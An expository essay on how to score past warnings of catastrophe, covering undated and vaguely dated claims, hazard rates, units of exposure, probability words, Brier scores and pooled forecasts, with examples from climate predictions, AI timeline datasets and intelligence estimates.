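A forecaster who gives no date should get less credit if she turns out to be right. If a famine kills a billion people in 2090, the claim "a famine will one day kill a billion people" comes true, and that counts against anyone who said it would never happen. But the claim would have fitted a famine in 2050 or 2190 equally well, so the forecaster did not predict the timing.

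The hazard-rate method gives the same answer. Suppose two forecasters each assume a constant hazard, the first with a median of 20 years and the second with a median of 200, and the disaster comes in the fifth year. That outcome was nearly nine times as probable under the first forecast, so the second forecaster earns less credit, though she would have lost less than the first if decades had passed without a disaster.

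*From Nostradamus To Fukuyama* describes how the French astrologer Nostradamus wrote 942 obscure verses, in no order and without dates, and readers matched them to events afterwards. Followers connect one verse with the death of King Henry II of France in 1559, although one supposedly matching detail, the lions on the shields, is false. With so many verses, a match is almost inevitable. If each verse had an independent 1 in 200 chance of seeming to fit a given royal death, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one seemed to fit.

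### When repeated caution is not repeated failure

Someone who repeatedly warns of an undated danger will be early every time but one. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) that this alone should not discredit the warnings. He imagines a doctor who advises a patient against taking 100 milligrams of an experimental drug because nobody knows if it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the doctor warns him not to go higher. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander concludes that saying an eventual disaster might come this time is not a false prediction if it doesn't come.

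That is a correct reading of the doctor's words. She said the dose might be unsafe, which is a statement about what people knew. If she had said "250 milligrams will kill you", the claim would have failed when the patient survived that dose.

Alexander also considers the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent Ukraine more powerful arms. Commentators mocked this fear after rocket launchers, longer-range missiles and fighter jets arrived without a nuclear response. He compares a theory that each new weapon carries a 2 percent chance of a nuclear strike with a theory that it carries none. Under the first theory, the chance of three deliveries without a strike is 0.98³, or about 0.94, so a reader who began at even odds would still be 48.5 percent confident in it.

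He contrasts this with an imaginary pundit, Penny Panic, who warns before each American election that a Republican victory will end democracy. Suppose she puts the chance at 90 percent, her listener puts it at 0.00001 percent, and the listener thinks they are equally likely to be right. His overall estimate starts at 45 percent and falls to 0.09 percent after Republicans win three elections without ending democracy. About 340 quiet deliveries would count against the 2 percent theory as much as those three elections count against Penny's. The Brier score for each quiet trial is also much lower for a 2 percent forecast (0.0004) than for a 90 percent forecast (0.81).

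When Penny's forecasts fail, her listener should return to the estimate he held before he heard them. Alexander gives the example of a pundit who kept announcing that Fidel Castro was about to die. The pundit would lose his credibility, but Castro's chance of dying each year would still be the one in the actuarial tables for a man his age.

### Does the hazard have to rise?

Alexander also treats Penny differently because a drug must become toxic at some dose and grows more dangerous as the dose rises, whereas nothing makes the end of democracy more likely from one election to the next. He thinks warnings deserve this patience when the chance of the predicted harm rises towards certainty.

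His arithmetic does not use this premise. It assigns the same 2 percent to every weapon, and a pundit who gave a 2 percent chance of dictatorship at each election would also have 48.5 percent credibility after three elections that did not lead to one. Penny loses credibility so quickly because she said 90 percent.

A rising hazard does explain why safe small doses are poor evidence about a large one. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that some dose up to 1,000 milligrams is fatal, and that the fatal level, if there is one, is equally likely to lie in any of the four steps. Before the first dose, the risk of each step is 12.5 percent. After three safe doses, the formula that Falk and colleagues use for the desk gives a 20 percent chance that any of the four is fatal, down from 50 percent. All of that risk now falls on the fourth dose, so its risk has risen from 12.5 to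 20 percent. The patient is right that the doctor's general suspicion is now less likely to be true, but his next dose is still more dangerous than his first was, as the doctor says.

The evidence that the hazard rises is stronger in some of Alexander's cases than in others. It comes from toxicology for drugs and from mortality tables for old men. For Ukraine, he argues that some provocation, such as a nuclear attack on Moscow, would certainly start a world war. That shows that a limit exists, but not that sending fighter jets comes close to it. The risk might even fall with each delivery if Russia's unfulfilled threats make its next threat less credible. Penny could also say that every Republican term weakens the courts and makes the next election more dangerous, which would give her warning the same form as the doctor's. The premise of a rising hazard is a poor way to separate sensible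 warnings from foolish ones, because anyone can adopt it.

Critics can object that the argument will shield any warning. A preacher who announces the end of the world every January can say that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and that he was only early. Treating a disaster as inevitable does have this effect. Falk and colleagues illustrate it with a story in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. Each bust he smashes without finding it makes him more confident that it is in the next one. In their formula, a probability that starts at 100 percent stays there no matter how many places turn out to be empty. Holmes was right about the pearl, but if he had been wrong, he would have learned it after smashing the last bust, while the preacher's forecast has no last year that could show he was wrong.

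The objection succeeds against people who give no numbers, but not against someone who states the size of a rising hazard, since the table above shows such a claim falling to 9 percent after 30 years. A forecaster who wants to use Alexander's argument should therefore say in advance how likely she thinks disaster is at the next step, and how much continued safety would change her mind. The doctor could say that she would believe the drug harmless if a patient survived 5,000 milligrams. The preacher could name the Sun as the cause of the disaster, but he would then have to wait many millions of years and would have no reason to warn anyone now.

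### Measuring exposure instead of time

The doctor's warning has no date, but it specifies a dose, so it isn't open-ended in the way the preacher's is. If nobody takes the drug for fifty years, those years provide no evidence about whether 1,000 milligrams is fatal, and the claim remains open. One patient who takes that dose can provide more evidence within hours.

Graham Greene's story of a rich man's party, which Falk and colleagues retell, illustrates the distinction. Six guests may each pull a cracker from a barrel. Their host says that five crackers hold large cheques and one holds a bomb, but he may be lying about the bomb. Suppose a guest thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the bomb is there. He would learn nothing by standing beside the barrel all evening. But after five people have pulled crackers safely, he should lower the chance of a bomb to one in seven. The chance that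 the last cracker will explode is also one in seven, up from one in twelve for the first.

Claims of this kind use the same calculation as before, with exposure in place of years. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p* of disaster, the survival probability after *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the disaster happens once some level is crossed, the survival probability is the chance, if the claim is true, that this level is higher than any reached so far. Suppose an engineer warns that a dam will burst when the water reaches some depth between 40 and 60 metres, with every depth in that range equally likely. A reader who starts at even odds that the warning is right will still be at even odds after ten years with the water at 35 metres. If the water then rises to 55 metres and the dam holds, the survival probability is 0.25 and the reader's confidence in the warning falls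 to 20 percent.

The scorer needs to know whether the claim is about a threshold or about a risk that recurs over time. If the danger depends only on a fixed threshold, a second month at 55 metres adds no evidence, just as a patient who has taken 500 milligrams a hundred times may have learned little about the effects of 1,000. If every month at 55 metres carries its own risk, the second month counts as much as the first. Similarly, years in which nobody builds a more capable machine do not test a warning that machines will become dangerous above a certain capability. Alexander treats the computing power behind AI systems as a dose, like the patient's.

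When a harm is slow to appear, exposure without harm counts as evidence against a warning only after enough time has passed for the harm to show. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after someone breathes it in, so workers' good health one year after exposure would not have been evidence against an early warning.

People can manipulate units of exposure as easily as default deadlines. If a critic splits one delivery of missiles into 50 shipments and applies the 2 percent to each, the probability of the theory of a nuclear response falls from 50 to 27 percent, even though Russia has faced no new provocation. A defender can claim after a long quiet period that only some higher level of provocation counted. The scorer should take the unit from the original warning. If the speaker warned about new types of weapon, a second shipment of an old type is not another test.

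## Claims with a loose date

Someone who warned in 1970 that famine would "soon" kill a billion people set a time limit, though not an exact one. Such a famine would clearly have been in time in 1971 and too late in 2070. The scorer has to decide where between those years the limit falls.

### Three deadlines for one phrase

A scorer can give each phrase an early, a middle and a late reading. The table lists these readings for warnings from 1970, with every deadline on 31 December.

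| Phrase | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | 1975 | 1980 | 2000 |
| "In the coming decades" | 1990 | 2000 | 2020 |
| "This century" | 1999 | 2000 | 2070 |
| "Within our lifetimes" | 2008 | 2018 | 2046 |

The dates for "soon" allow 5, 10 and 30 years. These are conventions, so a scorer who thinks "soon" means less time for a war than for a melting ice sheet can write a separate row for each. "In the coming decades" covers at least two decades, and a speaker who had more than five in mind would probably have said "within a century". "This century" ended with 1999 in popular usage and with 2000 by strict counting, while the late reading takes it to mean the next hundred years. That reading is strained for a forecast made in 1970 but would be natural for a speech in December 1999. The dates for "within our lifetimes" require a life table.

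As with the event and the threshold, the scorer has to fix these readings before she checks the outcome. Otherwise, after a famine in 1985, an admirer could read "soon" as 30 years and a critic could read it as 10. If she already knows the outcome, she should at least apply one published table to every claim, including reassurances, which, unlike forecasts of catastrophe, are more likely to fail under a later deadline.

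No famine on that scale has occurred, so by 2026 a warning that one would come "soon" or "in the coming decades" has failed on every reading. When the verdict depends on the reading, the scorer should report the verdict for each. She needs the middle reading only when she has to give a single date, such as when sorting claims by deadline.

### Whose lifetimes?

Suppose a speaker aged 38 told an audience in 1970 that famine would kill a billion people "within our lifetimes". The phrase could refer to the lifetime of the speaker, a typical adult listener or the youngest person then alive. A life table, which gives the average remaining years of life at each age, can be used to convert each interpretation into a date.

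Bell and Miller (2005) describe two kinds of life table in *Life Tables for the United States Social Security Area 1900-2100*. A period table combines the death rates at all ages in one short period, usually one to three years. A cohort table follows the people born in one year through their whole lives. The two methods give very different life expectancies when death rates are falling. Using official figures, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A technical note on life expectancy and social security* (2021) gives Americans born in 1930 a life expectancy of 59.7 years by the period method and 69 years by the cohort method. The cohort figure is the better guide to how long "our lifetimes" lasted, although it depends on deaths that nobody in 1970 could have known about.

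The speaker was born in about 1932, so a life expectancy at birth of 69 years puts the deadline at 2001. This is too early, because that average includes people who died as children, and the speaker had already reached 38. If a tenth of his generation died before that age, at an average age of 10, the others lived to about 76 on average (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 75.6 = 69), which moves the deadline to 2008.

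The listener in this example is an adult of 30, born in 1940. The Social Security Administration's *Cohort Life Expectancy* (2024) gives a life expectancy at birth of 70.1 years for men born that year and 76.4 for women. The average is 73.2, using the agency's assumption of 1,050 male births for every 1,000 female births. If 7 percent of this generation died before 30, at an average age of 7, the rest lived to about 78 on average, so the deadline is 2018. The deadline would be earlier for an older listener.

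The youngest person alive was a baby born at the end of 1970. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives a newborn boy a life expectancy of 75.8 years at 2023 death rates, which puts the deadline in 2046. People born in 1970 have lived through different death rates, but the deadline could have passed by 2026 only if their life expectancy were about 56 years or less. Even men born in 1940 had a life expectancy of 70.1 years, so a better estimate would still put the deadline after 2026.

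| Whose life | Born | Average age at death | Deadline | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker | 1932 | 76 | 2008 | Failed |
| An adult listener | 1940 | 78 | 2018 | Failed |
| The youngest person alive | 1970 | 76 | 2046 | Open |

(The baby's figure is lower than the listener's because it covers only males and includes deaths in childhood.)

The scorer could record the claim as "Failed in 2018 if the phrase covers the adults in the audience; open until 2046 if it covers children born that year." If twelve other claims on the list have failed on every reading, the total is "12 or 13 failed". The scorer should also say which reading the text supports best. A speaker who says "our" to a hall of adults most naturally means himself and them, and would more likely have said "our children's lifetimes" if he meant to include babies, so "failed" is the better-supported verdict here.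 If he had said "before I die", the deadline would clearly be his own death.

A defender could object that an average is the wrong measure, because many people outlive it. Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, turned 38 in 1970 and died at 93, according to The Daily Signal's *Paul Ehrlich’s Failed Doomsday Predictions Expose the Media’s Climate Alarmism Double Standard*. He outlived the speaker's deadline in the table by about 17 years. But if the deadline were the speaker's actual death, nobody could write it down in advance, and a 1970 forecast would fail within a year if the speaker died in 1971. If the deadline were the death of a group's last survivor, it could fall as late as 2080, when a baby born in 1970 would reach 110. People could also stretch it further by redefining the group, as the Jehovah's Witnesses' changing use of "generation" shows.

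A critic might also prefer the speaker's own life because of the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people who forecast human-level AI expect it towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. If forecasters generally thought this way, "our lifetimes" would probably mean "my lifetime". But Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, compared 55 forecasts with the forecasters' life expectancies and found only 12, or 22 percent, within five years of the expected death. Using a revised version of the same data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait.

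### Reducing a forecast to one year

Before Armstrong and Sotala could make such comparisons, they had to give every forecast a date. They studied forecasts of human-level AI, whose arrival is not in itself a catastrophe, but the forecasters used the same loose phrases as people who warn of disaster. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation, and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Only 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these to a median date, the date by which the forecaster thought human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of existing.

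| What the forecaster gave | What Armstrong recorded | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down | "Between 2020 and 2045" becomes 2032 |
| A year with a 50 percent chance | That year | "An even chance by 2040" becomes 2040 |
| A collection of expert opinions | The median expert's year | 2025, 2040 and 2090 become 2040 |
| A date only for weaker or stronger AI | That date | "Superintelligence by 2050" becomes 2050 |

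"Within thirty years" and "during this century" were hard to classify because each can describe either a range or an end date. If someone said "within thirty years" in 2000, a scorer would record the midpoint, 2015, if she treated the phrase as a range, and 2030 if she treated it as an end date. Armstrong read extracts from the papers and decided case by case. He explains in *AI timeline prediction data* that he used only dates that somebody had actually predicted and midpoints of ranges. He also kept his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, although he no longer stood by it.

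The method was good enough for Armstrong and Sotala to test whether experts agreed with each other. Experts' forecasts were often fifty years apart, and coding errors of a decade would not have closed those gaps.

The method discards information needed to tell which forecasts have failed. It records a forecast of AI "between 2000 and 2040" as 2020. If there was no such AI in 2021, the recorded date had passed, but the forecaster still had 19 years left. The method also drops the probability, recording both "AI will certainly exist by 2040" and "AI has an even chance of existing by 2040" as 2040. Even a perfect forecaster should see half of her median dates pass without the event, so a forecast hasn't failed just because its median date has passed.

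AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, points out that Armstrong's rules can assign dates 50 years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", although people who use these phrases probably mean much the same thing. The project therefore recorded up to two dates for each statement. One is the earliest date by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist, and the other is the latest date at which it implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. A statement that AI will not exist in 2050 gives only the second date.

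Recording two dates preserves more of the original statement, but it can also mislead. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000. Under its rules the first date is 3000, although the speaker surely expects AI much earlier. The choice of method also changed the median date. AI Impacts revised the dataset by removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries and adding some missing predictions, which left 65 predictions. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030 both before and after this revision, while the medians of the two new dates were 2037 and 2033.

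A scorer can also decline to convert a vague phrase into a date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland reconstructs the past forecasts of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Lifland treats "2030" as the middle of that year, which is sensible for a median, whereas a deadline of 2030 would run to 31 December. From 2013 to 2017, Kokotajlo thought that AI matching human abilities might plausibly arrive within his lifetime, and Lifland lists his forecast for those years as unknown. A date estimated from Kokotajlo's life expectancy would not have been his median, because he had called the arrival only plausible.

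### Seventy-nine forecasts of climate apocalypse

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University gathered 79 predictions of climate catastrophe by public figures for their *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019), using online sources and internet searches. They worked from the text of the original sources, as a scorer should, and looked up each speaker's birth year and background in places such as Wikipedia. The predictions go back to the first Earth Day in 1970, but 68 of the 79 date from after 2000.

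*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examines 79 extreme climate forecasts. By the end of 2020, the deadlines of 48 of them, or 61 percent, had passed uneventfully. Later forecasts did not allow more time than earlier ones, with an average of 22 years for the 11 made before 2000 and 21 years for the 68 made since. Carnegie Mellon University summarised the analysis in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021).

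About 43 percent of the 79 predictions did not mention any uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it in 81 percent of their forecasts, and other speakers in less than half of theirs. Rode and Fischbeck also counted search results for the forecasts and found that those without any stated uncertainty tended to have more results. They suggest that media coverage which favours non-scientists may therefore be "anti-uncertainty" rather than "anti-science". They advise scientists to make smaller predictions over shorter periods, so that people can learn how far to trust them.

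If confident forecasts are easier to find online, as the finding about search results suggests, a list that depends on internet searches will probably contain too many of them. The true share of forecasts without stated uncertainty may then be lower than 43 percent. Forecasts can also become easy to find because they failed and somebody mocked them. The 79 predictions are therefore ones the public is likely to come across, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often climate forecasts fail in general.

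Fischbeck describes all the expired forecasts as wrong. That is fair when someone predicted a disaster for a specific year without qualification, but more than half of the 79 forecasts mentioned some uncertainty, and a speaker who gave disaster only a modest chance was not refuted when it did not happen. Rode also argues that people can only observe apocalyptic forecasts when they fail. This is true of forecasts of human extinction, but not of the "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" that Prince Charles, Rode's own example of a failed forecaster, warned about, because plenty of people could have survived to observe it.

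### Claims that are still open

Suppose that all 48 expired predictions failed. The failure rate is then 100 percent of the claims that had come due (48 of 48) or 61 percent of all the claims on the list (48 of 79). Critics will prefer the higher figure and defenders the lower one, but the other 31 claims were still open at the end of 2020. Counting them as failures, which would make the final rate 100 percent, assumes that nothing will happen before their deadlines. Presenting 61 percent as the failure rate treats them as successes, because the final rate will be that low only if all 31 come true.

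The rate for the whole list can also fall without any forecast coming true. If public figures had issued 79 more warnings in December 2020, all for 2050, that rate would have dropped from 61 to 30 percent (48 of 158), while the rate among expired claims would have stayed at 100 percent.

A tally that leaves out open claims can still be unfair, because a warning can come true on any day before its deadline but can fail only when the deadline arrives. If 100 warnings of local famines all have deadlines 20 years away, and 20 of them come true at an even pace, then after ten years 10 have come true and none has failed, so the success rate among settled claims is 100 percent. After 20 years it is 20 percent. The scorer avoids this distortion by counting every claim due by a chosen date, whether it failed or came true, and listing later ones separately. She can note that a later claim has already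 come true, but she should leave it out of the rate until its deadline.

Campaigners often report only the claims that have expired. According to the Washington Examiner's *Goose eggs*, a report by Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy listed 30 predictions and concluded that none of the apocalyptic ones "with due dates as of today" had come true. Counting only expired predictions is legitimate as long as readers know how many were left out. It also requires checking the dates. One of the newspaper's examples, a 1971 forecast of an ice age by 2021, still had about two years to run when the report appeared in 2019.

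Expired claims may also differ from open ones in ways that affect how often they come true. Forecasts with short deadlines expire first, so any early tally consists mostly of forecasts from people who expected disaster soonest. In Rode and Fischbeck's list, at most 11 of the 48 expired predictions can date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 68 later ones must have expired, with deadlines of 20 years at most. The average deadline for all 68 was 21 years, so the average for those still open must be at least 22. If the expired ones had allowed 10 years on average, the open ones would average about 34. The failure of every short-range forecast is a good reason to distrust the next short-range forecast, but it is weaker evidence about a forecast for 2060.

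Armstrong and Sotala ran into a related problem when they examined 15 failed predictions of AI. The predicted waits were distributed much like those in their whole collection, where 16 to 25 years was a common choice, so they concluded that newer predictions may well suffer from the same errors. But as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out, comparing failed predictions with all predictions is not the same as comparing old ones with new ones. A forecast from 1970 that allowed 100 years is old, but it could not have failed by 2012. To find out whether forecasters had changed, one would have to compare all the predictions from the earlier period with all those from the later one, including the claims that are still open.

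## Claims worded as possibilities or probabilities

More than half of the climate forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected mentioned some uncertainty. When the deadline of such a forecast passes without the disaster, the scorer still has to work out what probability the speaker gave it, often from only a word such as "likely" or "could".

### Words with odds and words without

In March 1951 American intelligence officials reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by its Soviet-bloc neighbours was "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department planner asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 percent. The planner was startled, because he had taken it to mean much less. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the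 wording, and that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

Kent drew up a chart with five grades of probability, from "almost certain" (93 percent, give or take 6) down to "almost certainly not" (7 percent, give or take 5). He left "possible", "could", "may" and "might" off the chart and reserved them for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds analysts could not estimate. Any horse in a ten-horse race can possibly win, however poor its chances, so calling a win possible gives no information about the odds. Kent also wanted these words used without modifiers. "May well" and "distinctly possible" hint at odds without stating them, and he suspected that writers liked such phrases because they sound definite but leave nobody responsible.

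In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark measured how far readers agree on what such phrases mean. He asked 240 intelligence analysts to put a percentage on each of 41 phrases, and gave 63 policy officers a shorter list. He counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. "Almost certainly", "probably" and "likely" met this standard. "Could", "might" and "possibly" did not, and neither did "serious possibility", for which only 49 percent of analysts' answers fell within that range. Policy officers also chose consistently lower figures than analysts, so they read a warning as less likely to come true than the analyst meant.

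The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

| Phrase | Kent's chart | Wark's survey | IPCC scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Probable, likely | 63–87% | 60–80% | 66–100% |
| About even, about as likely as not | 40–60% | Not asked | 33–66% |
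| Probably not, unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not, very unlikely | 2–12% | Not asked | 0–10% |
| Possible, could, might | No odds | No agreement | Not on the scale |

Kent listed "virtually certain" as a synonym for "almost certain", so the phrase could mean 90 percent in an intelligence report but means at least 99 percent in an IPCC report. A scorer should therefore apply a scale only to writers who were following it. Even that may not be enough, because IPCC authors have been criticized for using their scale inconsistently, as Janzwood mentions in *Confident, likely, or both?*. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that readers may interpret a probability word differently depending on how serious the outcome is, so "likely" may suggest different odds for a famine than for a wet summer.

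It would be a mistake to score "could", "might" and "possibly" as an even chance, even though 50 percent was the most common answer for them in Wark's survey. When a respondent marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so the answer of someone who thought, as Kent did, that "possible" covered everything from 10 to 90 percent was recorded as 50 percent.

A claim that a disaster "could" happen by 2030 can't be scored as a failure if the disaster doesn't come, or as a success if it does, unless the speaker gave odds somewhere else. The exception is when "could" describes a capability, as in Kent's example that the Soviets could develop a certain radar. Similarly, the claim that an asteroid ten kilometres wide could wipe out humanity is about the effects of an impact, which physicists can examine without waiting for one.

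Hedged wording can accompany accurate forecasting. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the written justifications of the 500 most accurate and the 500 least accurate forecasters in its sample from an online forum. The accurate forecasters made a larger share of uncertain statements. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" were more typical of them, while the inaccurate forecasters were more likely to write "it will be" or "there will be". But everyone on the forum also had to give a percentage, so the hedges did not obscure how probable they thought an event was. When a hedged forecast has no number, the scorer has to decide what probability the wording implies.

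### Asking readers for the number

An evaluator can ask other people what a forecast's wording means. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a four-step method for doing this. First, the researchers listed every event that a document forecast, keeping close to its wording and leaving out forecasts that depended on another event. Second, several readers studied the document and wrote down the probability they thought its author had meant for each event, rather than their own estimate. Third, other people, who saw neither the document nor these probabilities, researched whether each event had happened. Finally, the researchers scored the average inferred probability for each event against the outcome, as if the author had stated it.

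Lehner and colleagues had readers estimate the probabilities implied by forecasts in 14 documents about subjects such as Iran, Sudan and terrorism. Nine of the documents came from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two from the US government. Together they contained 237 forecast events. Readers mostly agreed about what the forecasts meant, with a correlation of 0.70, although one reader's estimates averaged 71 percent and another's 62 percent.

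Whether an event had happened was harder to judge. When two raters both gave an answer, they agreed 79 percent of the time, and 50 of the 237 events were left without a verdict. One of the 50 was the forecast that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers had estimated its probability at 70, 50 and 30 percent, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had happened.

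The 187 remaining forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the inferred probabilities implied. Of the 51 events with an inferred probability of around 90 percent, 41 happened, as did one of the 13 at around 10 percent. Over the whole scale, the inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points. But the average distance between a forecast's probability and its outcome was 0.36, not much better than the 0.50 from forecasting 50 percent every time.

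Lehner and colleagues attribute the forecasters' average error to their choice of events. The forecasters left out easy calls and mostly described events they thought would probably happen, so most of their forecasts fell between 70 and 90 percent. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes only 75 percent forecasts will have an average error of 0.375. People who warn of catastrophe also choose their subjects, so a scorer should not compare their average error with that of someone who forecasts elections.

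Hindsight could still have biased the readers, since eleven of the documents were already several years old when they read them. The readers gave their figures for the other three before the events were due, and calibration was about the same. That is reassuring, but three documents is a small sample. The scorer can at least hide the date and the speaker's name from her readers.

An advantage of this method over asking experts for numbers is that it is applied to what they published. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) uses it to compare analysts' reports with a prediction market on the same events, because requiring numerical forecasts might put experts who normally write in words at a disadvantage.

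### How much a vague word loses

Some analysts defend such words by arguing that nobody can judge world politics finely enough to justify a percentage. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from the tournaments that Mellers and colleagues describe. The forecasts were percentages that 1,832 volunteers gave for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

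Friedman and colleagues rounded each percentage to match the coarser wording that intelligence analysts commonly use, then recalculated the Brier scores. A phrase such as "we judge" means only "more likely than not", so for that version they changed every forecast above 50 percent to 75 percent and every forecast below 50 percent to 25 percent. They used three steps for "low", "moderate" and "high confidence", and seven for lists of probability words like Kent's. The seven steps were either equal or narrower at both ends, as official American guidance now prescribes. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

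| Forecasters | Two steps | Three steps | Seven equal steps | Seven official steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in teams | 49% | 18% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| The top 2 percent | 562% | 236% | 40% | 6% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most because they often gave very high or very low figures and were right to. If someone says 2 percent and the event does not happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25 percent raises it to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. A few such cases raise the average loss, but even the median loss for the top group was 142 percent when forecasts were rounded to two steps. Most other forecasters' extreme figures carried much less information. When Friedman and colleagues rounded everyone's forecasts below 14 percent to a single value, the median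 score improved very slightly.

This matters for warnings of catastrophe because the serious ones often give low probabilities. "Very unlikely" on the IPCC scale covers both 0.1 percent and 10 percent, although a danger with a 10 percent chance deserves a hundred times the attention. The difference between 1 and 5 percent is worth recording when the forecaster has a strong record, but it may mean little coming from most people. The study cannot show whether anyone can draw such distinctions decades ahead, since its forecasts came an average of 76 days before their questions closed.

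### Scoring a range

A forecaster who distrusts single figures may offer a range, such as "a 10 to 30 percent chance of famine". *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) generalises the Brier score to forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. But a scoring rule should also make honest reporting the forecaster's best strategy, as Brier's rule does for a single figure. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no fixed rule can do this for ranges. A fixed rule that never gives anyone a reason to misreport a range must give every forecast the same score, so its scores can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones.

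Suppose Ana believes that the chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 10 and 30 percent, and Ben believes it is exactly 10 percent. A scoring rule that never rewards misreporting must not let Ana gain by saying "10 percent", even if that is the true chance, or let Ben gain by saying "10 to 30 percent". Their two reports must therefore receive the same average score when the true chance is 10 percent. The same argument applies to every figure in Ana's range, so the rule cannot reward a forecaster for giving the correct figure instead of the range. It also applies to the range "0 to 100 percent", so the rule cannot reward precision at all.

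Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast and adding chance. Suppose a town must decide how high to build a sea wall and pays Ana a share of what it gains from the decision. If the town always planned for the middle of her range, she could say "20 percent" instead of giving the range and lose nothing. Instead, the town waits for her report, draws a point in the range at random and builds for that. Since any point in the range may determine her pay, she does best to report the ends she believes are right. The proof assumes that she weighs her own uncertainty with the same probabilities as the draw, which a real forecaster might not do.

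Nobody made such an arrangement with the people who issued old warnings, so the scorer can only calculate the Brier score at both ends of the range and report both. For "10 to 30 percent", the scores are 0.01 and 0.09 if nothing happens, and 0.81 and 0.49 if the famine comes. She should not take only the better score, because then "0 to 100 percent" would earn a perfect score whatever happened.

### Scoring a single number

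If no famine comes by 2030, a forecast that gave famine a 10 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.01, and one that gave it a 90 percent chance has a score of 0.81, where lower is better. The outcome refutes neither forecast, even if we count a forecast as refuted when something happens that it gave less than a 5 percent chance, because the 90 percent forecast still gave "no famine" a 10 percent chance. But the outcome should lower a reader's confidence in the 90 percent forecast far more. A reader who began at even odds between that forecast and a sceptic's claim that there would be no famine should now be only 9 percent confident in the forecast. If the forecast had been 10 percent, the reader should still be 47 percent confident in it.

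"Failed" is the wrong entry for a claim worded as a possibility or probability. The scorer can write "no famine by 2030, stated chance 10 percent, Brier score 0.01" and leave the claim out of the count of failures. If the speaker wrote "likely" instead of a number, the entry has a range of scores, from 0.36 if the word meant 60 percent to 0.76 if it meant 87 percent.

A score of 0.01 does not prove skill, because someone who said "zero" without thinking would have scored better. Scores can distinguish a careful forecaster from a complacent one only if a disaster occurs or there are many forecasts to compare.

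### Ten warnings or one?

Suppose ten people each give a different disaster a 10 percent chance, and the disasters are independent. Even if all ten probabilities are correct, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) that none of the disasters happens and a critic can list "ten failed warnings."

With thirty such warnings, the chance that none of the disasters happens falls to 0.04. A scorer who has set her limit at 5 percent can then reject the claim that all thirty disasters had an independent 10 percent chance, although she still cannot say which warnings put it too high. A sceptic who gave each disaster a one-in-a-thousand chance would have put the chance of no disasters at 0.97, which makes the record about 23 times as likely under his estimate as under the 10 percent claim. Scorers therefore need to pool the warnings of people who only ever say "10 percent" to hold them to account.

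The chance of a quiet outcome is 0.35 only if the ten warnings are about different things. If all ten people give a 10 percent chance to the same famine, the chance of a quiet outcome is 0.9, because only one famine could happen. The table shows how confident a reader should be in the warnings if he started at even odds between them and a sceptic's claim that no disaster would happen.

| Warnings of 10 percent | Chance that nothing happens | Reader's confidence afterwards |
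|---|---|---|
| One | 0.90 | 47% |
| Ten, about unrelated disasters | 0.35 | 26% |
| Thirty, about unrelated disasters | 0.04 | 4% |
| Ten or thirty, about the same disaster | 0.90 | 47% |

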